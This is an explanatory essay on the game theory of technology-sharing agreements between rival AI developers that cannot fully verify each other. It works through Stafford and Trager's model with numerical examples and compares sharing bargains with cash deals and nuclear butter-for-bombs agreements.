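# Technology-Sharing Bargains Under Imperfect Monitoring: Can Rivals Keep a Restraint Agreement They Cannot Fully Verify?

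## What a technology-sharing bargain is and what each side can observe

A technology-sharing bargain is an agreement between two rivals racing to develop a dangerous technology. The leader shares some of its discoveries with the laggard, and in return the laggard stops pursuing the decisive technology, the breakthrough both sought. The usual precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked whether competitors in artificial intelligence (AI) could strike a similar deal.

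No court or government can compel two great powers to keep a deal, so the deal has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side must find it in its own interest to comply for as long as the deal runs. That interest depends partly on what the other side would notice. Governments and companies guard their research, so neither rival can expect to see everything in the other's laboratories. The question is whether the bargain can still hold, and how much each side must see for it to hold.

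Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead in a field where some later discovery, nobody knows which, will give a lasting advantage to whoever makes it first. The leader offers to hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, if the laggard closes its own programme. The laggard then gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure of reaching the decisive technology first. Both also face a smaller risk of accidents, since only one country is trying out untested technology. But each knows that the other could cheat. The laggard could take the discoveries and keep a hidden laboratory, and the leader could conceal a new discovery to avoid handing over an older one.

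### The race as a prisoner's dilemma and as a trust dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In the model, two identical countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff A and the other a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

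If a country's rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also imposes the cost c on both countries. The country therefore does better by accelerating only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c. If the rival has already accelerated, both countries bear c anyway, so accelerating too is always the better reply. The table uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, which make the gain from accelerating alone equal to 2.

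| What the two countries do | Payoff to the country if c = 1 | Payoff to the country if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 | 6 |
| The country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |

With c = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (7 rather than 6) or accelerates (5 rather than 3). Both therefore accelerate and receive 5, although both would prefer the 6 from mutual restraint. Information alone cannot fix this, because a country that knew for certain that its rival was holding back would still accelerate. Information helps only if somebody can use it to punish a country that has broken the agreement.

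With c = 3, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, and each country wants to do what the other does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and writers on international relations also call it a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the only reason to race is the fear that the rival is racing. Information solves this problem because a country that believes its rival is holding back has no reason to cheat.

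Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far beyond human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. They argue that if ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing assume, then rivals would have reason to attack the project before its completion, loss of control over the system would threaten the state that built it, and the few people in command of it could overturn that state's political order. In their illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. (The printed pairs fit the text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) A state that puts the probability of its rival's restraint at q expects 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back whenever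 q exceeds one in nine. They therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because the more the parties prefer mutual restraint to a race, the less confidence each needs that the other will hold back.

They also describe the opposite case, in which the United States decides to build ASI. It thinks that building ASI carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, which the United States considers equally bad. If it had put China's chance at 5 per cent, the same reasoning would have led it to abstain.

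Which dilemma applies thus depends on the size of several factors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), varies four: the gap in capability between two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether ASI is feasible, and the harm from losing control of it. When that harm is low and the two states are nearly equal in capability, a race is the only stable outcome. When the harm is higher, the outcomes include Trust, where both states prefer a mutual pause but fear pausing alone, and Safe Harmony, where both find it rational to pause. In a further region, Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Subversion is especially relevant to a bargain that asks the laggard for restraint. The boundaries between these regions depend on assumptions that nobody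 can currently check, including a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing with standard precautions.

Governments may also disagree about these magnitudes. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks alike, which they list as a limit of their model. A government convinced that a race would be ruinous cannot be sure that its rival agrees. The prisoner's dilemma is the more cautious assumption for testing a bargain, because an agreement that survives a real temptation to cheat will also survive when cheating brings no gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a more recent paper on AI agreements, keeps this assumption. It ranks an unanswered breakout (a secret or sudden advance) above cooperation, cooperation above a race, and a race above waiting while the rival advances.

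### How repetition can enforce restraint

Players who face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can sustain a better outcome than they would reach by playing it once. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives three conditions for this. The players must care enough about the future, they must have enough information to base future rewards and punishments on what each has done, and the punishments must be credible, meaning that the punisher would want to carry them out when the time came.

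Economists express the first condition with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one period later. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 today. The punishment is usually a trigger strategy, in which each side cooperates until it detects a violation and then stops cooperating. Under a grim trigger, cooperation never resumes. This threat is credible in a prisoner's dilemma because racing is each side's best response once it expects the other to race.

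Suppose now that monitoring is perfect, so that each party sees every past action of the other at once and without error. Cheating then brings a gain, g, for one period only, and from the next period on it costs the cheater the difference between cooperation and racing, a loss L in every period. Restraint is self-enforcing if the one-time gain does not exceed the discounted sum of the losses:

g ≤ δL / (1 − δ)

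In Wolitzky's two-player example, each player gets 2 per period if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 3. The one-time gain from cheating is therefore g = 1, and the loss in each later period without cooperation is L = 2. Cooperation can last if δ is at least one third. At δ = 0.5, the future loss is worth 2, twice the gain.

The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each party expects the other to race, both will race forever, because neither can do better by stopping alone. Cooperation also fails if both know in advance which round is the last. Neither can punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. Expecting this, they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

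A technology race does end, when somebody reaches the decisive technology, but nobody knows the date. Abraham and colleagues build this into a repeated version of their model. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case both countries collect interim returns from lesser advances and choose again. They then compare permanent restraint under a grim trigger with a single violation followed by a permanent race. If one sets the interim returns equal whatever the countries do, their condition for restraint reduces to

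c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

The prize on the right is now weighted by the probability that AGI arrives during the round in which the cheater is alone. With the numbers from the first column of the table, where a single play of the game ends in a race, restraint holds as long as the chance of a breakthrough in any one round is below one half. Returns earned before AGI arrives can also make restraint easier to sustain if mutual restraint yields more than mutual racing, or harder if accelerating alone is lucrative.

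That result assumes that the victim of cheating sees it and responds in the next round. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that a punishment can deter only if a country has some way to find out that its rival is not cooperating.

### What a party might observe

In a technology-sharing bargain, the "actions" of repeated-game theory cover several things, some much easier to hide than others. Stafford and Trager model them as distinct steps in each period. A party decides whether to do research, may or may not make a discovery, and uses new technology at some risk of an accident that harms both sides. The party that is ahead decides how much to share. What each step would reveal depends on who is observing it.

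| What a party might see | What it tells the leader about the laggard | What it tells the laggard about the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | Whether the laggard is keeping its promise | Little, since the leader is free to do research |
| Discoveries | Whether secret research has succeeded | Whether the leader has something new and so owes a transfer |
| Use of new technology | Whether the laggard has knowledge that the leader never gave it | Whether the leader is exploiting discoveries that it has not reported |
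| Technology handed over | Nothing new, since the leader chose it | Whether a transfer arrived and what it contained |

Because research is uncertain, effort does not always lead to discovery. A laggard can run a secret programme for years and find nothing, and a leader can work hard and have nothing to share. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, it cannot tell whether a missing transfer is due to cheating or bad luck.

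Use of a technology is harder to conceal. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can probably hide its gains only by not turning them into commercial products and giving up the profit. They expect large-scale cheating by a laggard to be hard to hide too, since the laggard would have to hire people and acquire resources. This reasoning is weaker for the decisive technology itself, because the payoff comes at the end and a cheat may be willing to wait for it. Stafford and Trager add that a leader's hidden progress need not trouble the laggard much, because it has already conceded the decisive technology to the leader.

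The transfer is the only step that the recipient always sees. The laggard can tell without an inspection whether a promised design or training programme has arrived, but not what the leader kept back. Stafford and Trager suggest that the parties might name particular milestones in advance and disclose them on a schedule. The laggard could then check deliveries against the schedule, although it would still have to judge whether each one was complete. The leader has no equivalent check, because the laggard promises to refrain from something and no delivery shows that it has done so.

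The two parties may also see different things. Wolitzky distinguishes public monitoring, where everyone receives the same signal, from the general case of private monitoring, where each party may receive its own. An accident that makes the news is a public signal, while an intelligence report on the rival's laboratory is private. With private signals, one side may start punishing the other without the other knowing why.

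A rival's capabilities also don't show whether it is complying. A laggard may be strong because the leader has shared a lot of technology, or weak despite a large secret programme. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found, in a formal model of military technology, that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether states discover that they are far apart or close together in capability.

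Another reason even willing states may prefer less inspection than is possible is that inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that help the other side in a conflict. Katzke and Futerman take this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use the trade-off between transparency and security to explain why arms control is rare.

### Imperfect monitoring and no monitoring

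*The IAEA Solution* claims in its abstract that technology-sharing bargains "do not require perfect monitoring capability by either party". This is a much weaker claim than that they require no monitoring. Monitoring is imperfect if a party sees one kind of action a month late, or misreads it one time in a hundred, but that party may still detect most violations. Without any monitoring, nothing a party sees depends on what the other has done.

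In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is impossible if the players cannot monitor each other at all. A player's future payoffs are the same whether or not it cheats, so the loss on the right-hand side of the condition above is zero. Any gain from cheating exceeds that loss, no matter how patient the player is.

In a technology race, a laggard that already receives the leader's lesser discoveries may not find secret research worthwhile, even if the leader could never catch it, because research costs money and can cause accidents that hurt the researcher too. Stafford and Trager note that this is so for some values of their parameters. In those cases, the bargain does not require monitoring the laggard. Where the laggard would otherwise gain from secret research, it must have some reason to expect a response to it.

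Stafford and Trager test two cases of hidden conduct. In one, the leader cannot see the laggard's research, and in the other, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. They describe monitoring in these cases as non-existent for one of the players, but that is true only of the hidden step. The leader still learns of the laggard's secret research if it causes an accident or if the laggard makes extensive use of the results, and the laggard still sees whether a transfer arrives. Stafford and Trager write that a party with no expectations about its adversary's behaviour cannot make an agreement that depends on that behaviour, and they think that in practice some ability to detect cheating on a grand scale will often be necessary.

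## Formal model: the bargain when both sides see everything

The baseline model, in which monitoring is perfect, shows when a leader and a laggard would want the bargain at all. The cases of hidden conduct are variations on this model.

The paper that contains it is an unrefereed draft. Stafford and Trager dated it July 2022, marked it "Preliminary" and asked readers not to cite or distribute it without permission. It is hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Stafford was a research scholar. In June 2026 GovAI still listed the 2022 version as a journal article in *International institutions and agreements*, a list of the centre's publications, although the paper names no journal. There seems to be no later version. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, November 2022) contains a different model and does not revise this one.

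### The moves and the payoffs

Two states each hold a stock of basic technology, which the model counts in whole units. The leader starts G units ahead, where G is at least 1. Every period then runs in the same order:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, which adds one unit to its stock. It also causes a failure with probability φ, and each failure costs both states λ. A failure might be an accident with a newly deployed system, its misuse by criminals, or a change that makes a crisis between states more dangerous.
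3. Both states learn of any discoveries and failures, and whether either state has reached the decisive technology.
4. The state that is ahead chooses how many units to hand over, from none to the whole gap.

Nobody knows how many units the decisive technology requires. Each discovery new to both states has the same chance θ of being decisive, however many came before it. The moves end when a state makes the decisive discovery. In every later period, the winner receives a prize τ and the other state loses κ. If both states make the decisive discovery in the same period, each has an even chance of winning.

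Each unit of basic technology also yields a total benefit α per period. The leader gets all of α if it alone holds the unit, and each state gets α/2 if both hold it. Handing over a unit therefore moves α/2 per period from the leader to the laggard without changing the total. The joint gain comes from the laggard's saved research costs and from fewer failures, since a unit the leader has already tried carries no risk of failure.

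| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new discovery is the decisive one | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected cost to each state of the failures from one research programme, per period | 0.25 |
| α | Benefit of one unit of basic technology, per period | 0.9 |
| τ | Benefit of being first to the decisive technology, per period | 1 |
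| κ | Cost of being second, per period | 4 |

Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older unit after each ordinary discovery, which keeps the gap at G, and shares nothing after the decisive discovery. A grim trigger takes effect if the leader makes an ordinary discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research.

If the bargain ends, the states usually race. In a Perpetual Race, both do research until one reaches the decisive technology, while in a Limited Race, a state drops out permanently once it has fallen far enough behind. In some cases, the expected benefit of research is so low that neither state does any. Stafford and Trager find that, for any parameter values, at least one of these outcomes is an equilibrium, so the threat to end the bargain is always credible.

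### What each side compares

The paper's main text describes the conditions for cooperation in words, and the moves and payoffs above are enough to write them as inequalities. Let C₁ and C₂ be the expected discounted payoffs of the leader and the laggard if both keep the bargain. Let R₁(g) and R₂(g) be their payoffs from a race that begins with a gap of g. All four exclude the income a state would have if nobody ever made another discovery.

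The laggard decides at the start of a period whether to do research, and it keeps the bargain if

C₂ ≥ R₂(G)

The leader is tempted at a different moment, just after a discovery, when it owes the laggard an older unit. If it withholds the unit, it keeps an additional α/2 in every later period, and the race starts with the gap at G + 1. The leader therefore shares if

C₁ − R₁(G + 1) ≥ α / [2(1 − δ)]

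The right-hand side is the present value of keeping one more unit to itself for ever. The payoffs from the bargain are

C₂ = { [δ/(1 − δ)] ν [(1 − θ)α/2 − θκ] − λφ } / [1 − δ(1 − νθ)]

C₁ = { [δ/(1 − δ)] ν [(1 − θ)α/2 + θ(α + τ)] − λφ − 1 } / [1 − δ(1 − νθ)]

In each period the leader makes a discovery with probability ν. If the discovery is ordinary, each state gains α/2 per period. If it is decisive, the laggard loses κ, while the leader gains τ and the whole α from a unit it does not share. The factor δ/(1 − δ) converts a payment that recurs from the next period onwards into its present value, and the denominator adds up the periods until the decisive discovery. The race payoffs are more complicated because the gap changes at random during a race and the laggard may overtake the leader.

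### A gap of two works, and gaps of one and three fail

With the values in the table, a leader who does research alone makes the decisive discovery with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 each period, so the discovery takes 25 periods on average. Being first instead of second is worth τ + κ = 5 per period, five times the cost of a period of research.

The laggard's payoff from the bargain, C₂, is about −2.4. It expects to be worse off than if all research stopped today, because the leader will almost certainly reach the decisive technology eventually and impose the cost κ. The laggard therefore accepts the bargain only if racing would be worse. When it is one unit behind, racing is worth about 1.7 to it, so it races. When it is two units behind, racing is worth about −4.7, so it accepts the bargain.

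The bargain is worth about 37.2 to the leader (C₁), and withholding a unit gains it 9. If the gap is 2 before the leader decides, withholding starts a race from a gap of 3, which is worth about 27.3. The leader would lose 9.8 by giving up the bargain, slightly more than the 9 it would gain, so it shares. If the gap is already 3 before the leader decides, the race is worth about 28.7 and the loss falls to 8.5, so the leader withholds. Each table entry is the left-hand side of a state's condition minus the right-hand side, so a positive number means the state cooperates.

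| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | 3.3 | The laggard defects |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 5.8 | −0.5 | The leader defects |
| 4 | 7.8 | −1.3 | The leader defects |

The signs match the results Stafford and Trager report for these parameters. The two columns move in opposite directions because both depend on the chance that the laggard overtakes the leader. Each additional unit of gap reduces the effect of that chance on the race payoffs to about 56 per cent of its previous size, which makes a race less attractive to the laggard and less threatening to the leader. The leader's margin at a gap of 2 is only 0.8 against a payoff of 37.2, so fairly small errors in the parameters could remove it. For some other parameter values, the bargain works at several gaps.

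### The Hopeless Laggard and Goldilocks effects

A race may become avoidable once one side is far enough ahead, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. Their first proposition states that this depends on α, the benefit of basic technology. If and only if α is at or below a threshold α*, there is some gap beyond which an equilibrium exists in which the laggard never does research.

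The laggard may stay out for two different reasons. It may simply give up, without receiving anything. A laggard with no realistic chance of winning still gains α/2 per period from each unit it discovers for itself, so it gives up only if this income does not cover the cost of research and the failures it causes:

[δ/(1 − δ)] ν α/2 < 1 + λφ

In the example, that requires α to be below about 0.33. Models of patent races contain a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, trace the discouragement of laggards to 1980s models in which firms observe and respond to their rivals' progress.

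Above that level, a distant laggard would do research unless the leader shared technology in exchange for restraint. A distant laggard that works alone makes discoveries about as fast as the leader would have shared them, so withholding keeps the leader only one unit further ahead. That extra lead raises the leader's payoff by α/2 per period, but failures in the laggard's research programme reduce it by λφ per period. The leader therefore shares with a very distant laggard only if α is no more than 2λφ, or 0.5 in the example. For α between 0.33 and 0.5, the risk of accidents is enough on its own to make the leader share with a laggard that could never catch up.

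The worked example has α = 0.9, above both levels. Basic technology is so profitable that the laggard always wants to do research, and the leader will tolerate the resulting accidents if it faces no real danger of losing. A deal is possible only if the laggard is close enough to threaten the leader but far enough behind to prefer a safe share of the technology to a gamble. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

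Their second proposition gives sufficient conditions for it. Discoveries must come often enough (a high ν), each must be unlikely to be decisive (a low θ), α must lie in a middle range above α*, and the stakes τ + κ must be high enough. If α rises too far, no gap works, because both sides' incentives to defect grow with it. The proposition rests partly on numerical computation, so it is weaker evidence than a full proof, though the worked example shows that the effect does occur. The main text gives no general numerical values for "high enough" and "low enough".

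### Higher stakes can make agreement possible

The bargain requires high stakes, even though a larger prize might seem to make racing more tempting. Stafford and Trager illustrate this by lowering κ, the penalty for coming second, from 4 to 1 and changing nothing else. No gap then supports the bargain. The laggard is now willing to concede the decisive technology even from one unit behind, but the leader refuses the bargain. The leader incurs κ only if the laggard overtakes it and wins, so a smaller κ makes a race less threatening. Even at a gap of 1, a race leaves the leader only about 7.8 worse off than the bargain would, while withholding the unit still gains it 9.

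The two conditions also give results for other values of κ.

| κ | Gaps at which the laggard cooperates | Gaps at which the leader cooperates | Gaps at which the bargain works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | None | None |
| 2 | All | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 or more | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 or more | 1 to 4 | 3 and 4 |

Higher stakes make the leader willing to share at larger gaps, but they also make a nearby laggard less willing to stay out, so the workable gap moves outwards. For rivals two units apart, raising κ from 1 to 4 makes the bargain possible, but raising it to 10 makes it impossible again because the laggard would rather race. Higher stakes therefore help ensure that some workable gap exists, but they may not help two particular states, whose own gap may not be workable. Stafford and Trager warn that the agreement they find between rivals only one unit apart at middling stakes may be an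 artefact of counting knowledge in whole units.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the effect is the opposite, and a pause can be stable under more conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller. Their states choose once between pausing and racing, and neither can reward or punish the other later, so a bigger prize can only increase the temptation to race. In a repeated game with sharing, a bigger prize also increases the leader's loss if the deal breaks down.

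### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes two states. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption and defend it by citing the concentration of computing power and talent that ASI would require. Stafford and Trager leave models with more states for later work. A third state able to join the race would weaken the bargain, because the leader could no longer ensure it finished first by making a deal with one laggard, and that laggard's restraint would no longer limit the world to a single dangerous programme.

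The model assumes that a unit of knowledge is the same for both states and takes the same expected effort at every stage. Stafford and Trager accept that measuring research gains is essential in practice, but treat it as secondary to working out the incentives. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes a different assumption about AI. Between the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field, research becomes ten times as productive for the same computing power. At full speed, the first half of that distance takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. These figures are scenario inputs, not measurements. But if progress does accelerate like this, a gap that stays constant in units shrinks when measured in time, and a laggard that would need years to catch up at the beginning of an agreement might need only months near the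 end. A rule of one old unit for each new one would then not keep the two sides' incentives constant.

**The power to withhold.** In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard learns from the leader only what the leader chooses to share. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by diffusion, meaning that it absorbs knowledge from the leader's research without an agreement. That figure follows from the scenario, and nobody has measured it directly. If real diffusion is close to that level, the leader has less to offer and the laggard loses less when sharing stops. Stafford and Trager recognise that AI innovations spread quickly across borders, but they reply that governments can slow the spread with export controls, limits on academic collaboration and even nationalisation. They count lifting such controls as one way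 of sharing. The bargain thus depends on the leader's ability to keep valuable knowledge at home when it chooses to.

**The states cannot see the end approaching.** Because θ is the same for every discovery, the states never learn that the decisive one is close, and the leader faces the same choice each time. Erkal and Minehart (2014), in *Optimal technology sharing strategies in dynamic games of R&D*, modelled firms that can see how close they are to the product market and can license intermediate research steps to their rivals. They found that firms become less likely to share as they get closer to the market. If governments could tell that the decisive technology was a few steps away, the leader would have fewer future periods of cooperation to lose and the laggard would have fewer deliveries to expect, so the bargain could break down before the race was over.

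The model leaves out sabotage, which Stafford and Trager name, along with conflict, as a possible extension. Fudenberg and Koh point to recent proposals in which the United States and China sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Such a threat could extend the bargain to larger gaps between leader and laggard, because a laggard too far behind to win a race might still be able to damage the leader's programme. It could also remove the leader's reason to share, if the leader would lose less by disabling the laggard's laboratories than by giving them technology.

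**The model allows no moves after the decisive discovery**, so the loser can never erode the winner's advantage. Roussel and colleagues cite the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. If the loser could catch up later, the effective values of τ and κ would be lower. That might not help the bargain, which fails in the worked example when κ falls to 1.

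**Fixed accident risks.** The baseline assumes that the chance φ of a failure does not depend on how intense the race is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, relaxes this assumption by letting states choose between waiting, deploying a safer version of a technology and deploying a more capable but riskier one. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win even by taking risks, the shared danger rises when the laggard catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes more risks while behind, and the danger falls when it catches up. A sharing bargain keeps the laggard behind but capable. Between bitter rivals, a race after a bargain collapsed could therefore be more dangerous than the baseline assumes. A leader that foresaw this would have more reason to keep sharing, but everyone would suffer more if it miscalculated.

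Accidents in the baseline are also limited. Each one causes a loss of λ and the game continues, and the decisive technology carries no risk to its owner. Fudenberg and Koh study the opposite case, in which a disaster permanently ends both competitors' profits. Their two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is. The firms do not share technology. The leader pauses because it fears the disaster, and the laggard keeps developing until it catches up, whereas a sharing bargain stops the laggard and preserves the gap.

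When a technology's main danger comes from the final step, fear of disaster may thus restrain rivals even if the leader shares no knowledge. The sharing bargain would not prevent that danger, because the leader keeps working towards the decisive technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that such agreements may not go far enough for the most dangerous technologies, and that a total ban on some research could be better for humanity.

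## Formal models: how the laggard's threat to resume racing binds the leader

Stafford and Trager let the leader in their model pay its rival to stop research, and found cases in which a cash deal collapses but a technology-sharing bargain holds. The leader pays only because the laggard might otherwise resume racing. If the laggard takes cash, it falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes, and its threat to resume racing weakens. Shared technology preserves that threat by letting the laggard keep pace.

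### Why a promise to pay can unravel

Suppose a laggard two units behind would give up racing for good if it fell five units behind. This requires basic technology to be less profitable than in the worked example, where the laggard never gives up. With ν = 0.4, the leader makes a discovery every 2.5 periods on average. If it pays cash and shares nothing, it needs three discoveries to widen the gap from 2 to 5, which takes 7.5 periods on average. The leader can then stop paying without setting off a race. Under the sharing bargain, the gap stays at 2.

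At a gap of 4, the laggard knows that the payments will end with the leader's next discovery. With δ = 0.95, a promise of 1 per period until that discovery is worth about 2.3, while the same promise forever would be worth 20. If racing from a gap of 4 is worth more to the laggard than the remaining payments, it will race as soon as the gap reaches 4. The leader then has no reason to pay at a gap of 4 either, so the payments will end one discovery sooner. The same reasoning applies at a gap of 3 and then at 2, so the two states never make the deal.

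Stafford and Trager find that a technology-sharing bargain holds where a cash deal fails if basic discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is far off. Quick discoveries ruin a cash deal because the laggard can tell with some confidence when the leader is about to stop paying. They don't harm a sharing bargain, and because the decisive discovery is distant, the laggard can expect the leader to share technology many times.

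A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Schwarz and Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, reach a similar conclusion about a state that threatens war to get concessions from a weaker one. When neither side can bind itself, a continuous stream of transfers works better than a lump sum. Such a stream can support a self-enforcing peace between risk-neutral parties even if the transfers shift the balance of power, though it may fail between parties that dislike risk.

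### When cash works as well or better

In Stafford and Trager's model, cash deals are self-enforcing for some parameter values, including some for which technology sharing fails. Slow discovery helps, for example. If ν were 0.02 instead of 0.4, a promise of 1 per period until the next discovery would be worth about 14.5 to the laggard, which might then accept the deal even knowing that the payments would eventually stop.

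Cash can also work when the laggard never gives up, as in the worked example. Suppose the leader pays a fixed sum at the end of each period until the decisive discovery, and both states race permanently if the leader misses a payment or the laggard does research. Because the leader keeps all its discoveries to itself, it gains a lot from the laggard's restraint. Avoiding a race is worth about 47 to the leader at a gap of 2 and still about 42 when the gap is enormous, because even a hopeless laggard would compete for the income from basic technology. The leader would therefore keep paying up to about 3.5 per period, however far ahead it got.

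| Initial gap | Smallest fixed payment the laggard accepts | Does the cash deal work? | Does technology sharing work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | No | No |
| 2 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2.7 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 2.5 | Yes | No |

Cash does better here because the leader can pay it in instalments. A payment of 3.2 per period would leave both states almost exactly as well off as the sharing bargain does. But under the cash deal the leader can never gain more by reneging than the 3.2 it owes that period, while each unit of technology is worth 9 and cannot be taken back once shared. The case for technology over cash is therefore narrower than the unravelling argument suggests, and it is strongest when the laggard would eventually drop out of a race.

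Stafford and Trager add that a cash deal may be safer once it is in place, because an unexpected event is less likely to bring the laggard back into the race as the gap widens. But they also find cases in which the leader pays for a while and then stops, even though a permanent race follows. In some of these cases, a sharing bargain would have prevented the race.

They also mention, but do not model, letting the laggard use the leader's technology without learning how it works, for instance through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders run a system that stays on its owner's computers. Since the laggard's own knowledge would not grow, its threat would presumably decay much as it does under a cash deal, and the leader could cut off access at any time.

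### What the threat replaces

In a sharing bargain, the laggard holds the leader to its promise by threatening to restart its own programme, because no court can enforce the agreement. If the two have agreed what the leader must share and when, the laggard can judge compliance from what it receives, without inspecting the leader's laboratories.

None of this helps the leader find out whether the laggard is cheating, and the leader can respond only to violations it learns about. Detection would be unnecessary if the laggard did not want to cheat, and models of nuclear bargaining show how concessions might remove its desire to do so.

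### Concessions for not building the bomb

Governments have tried to use their ability to build nuclear weapons as leverage. Volpe (2018, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) recounts that American intelligence noticed several allies doing this in 1975. At various times, Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea sought military assistance and defence commitments from Washington, and Japan sought the return of Okinawa.

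*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), models the exchange of concessions for nuclear restraint as bargaining with no fixed end. One state can build nuclear weapons at some cost, and its rival can make concessions or launch a preventive war. Weapons would earn the state a better share of whatever the two are disputing. The rival can therefore offer nearly that share in advance, and the state accepts because it saves the cost of building. If the concessions stop, the state builds.

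In a hypothetical example, two states divide a benefit of 1 in each period. The potential builder gets 0.3 per period without nuclear weapons and would get 0.5 with them. Building costs 0.9 once and takes one period, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the rival offers 0.4 in every period, the builder's income has a present value of 4. If the builder accepts 0.4 now and secretly builds, it pays 0.9 and then gets 0.5 in every later period, which also has a present value of 4. An offer slightly above 0.4 therefore makes building worse than continuing to accept the offer, and the rival still keeps more than it would against a nuclear-armed opponent.

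This calculation does not depend on the rival seeing the programme. In a guest post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Spaniel concluded that if the offers are large enough, a promise not to build is credible even when the rival cannot observe building at all. Of these models, this one comes closest to solving the leader's problem without monitoring.

The result holds only when building is neither too cheap nor too expensive, or, as *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) puts it, when the costs are bearable but unattractive. If building cost 1.8 or more in the example, the state would not build even without a concession, so it would get none. If building is very cheap, the rival must concede almost everything that weapons would win, and may prefer war. In that case, the threat of war deters building if the rival has good intelligence. With poor intelligence, both states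 act unpredictably, and the rival sometimes attacks a state that was not building.

Spaniel infers from this that a state may gain when its own nuclear option becomes more expensive. He argues that weapons inspections can have this effect. Inspectors cannot see everything, but they can rule out the cheapest places to build, which raises the cost, so a smaller concession is enough. In a reply to the same post, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who had blamed the Iraq War of 2003 on imperfect information, argued that inspections matter mainly for what they reveal. If inspections are informative enough, they wrote, a state that expects to be caught does not try to build, and its rival does not attack on ambiguous evidence. The two mechanisms can coexist, and a technology-sharing bargain could use either. Inspectors who forced a cheating laggard into small, inefficient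 laboratories would help the leader even if they never found the laboratories.

Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a seminar at Stanford University, described a case that closely parallels the unravelling of cash deals. A state expects to lose the ability to build weapons. Its rival would like to promise lasting concessions but will stop making them once the state can no longer build, so the state builds while it can. Spaniel adds that uncertainty can also defeat a deal. If the rival does not know how capable the state is or what it has already done, its best offer may leave some chance that the state builds.

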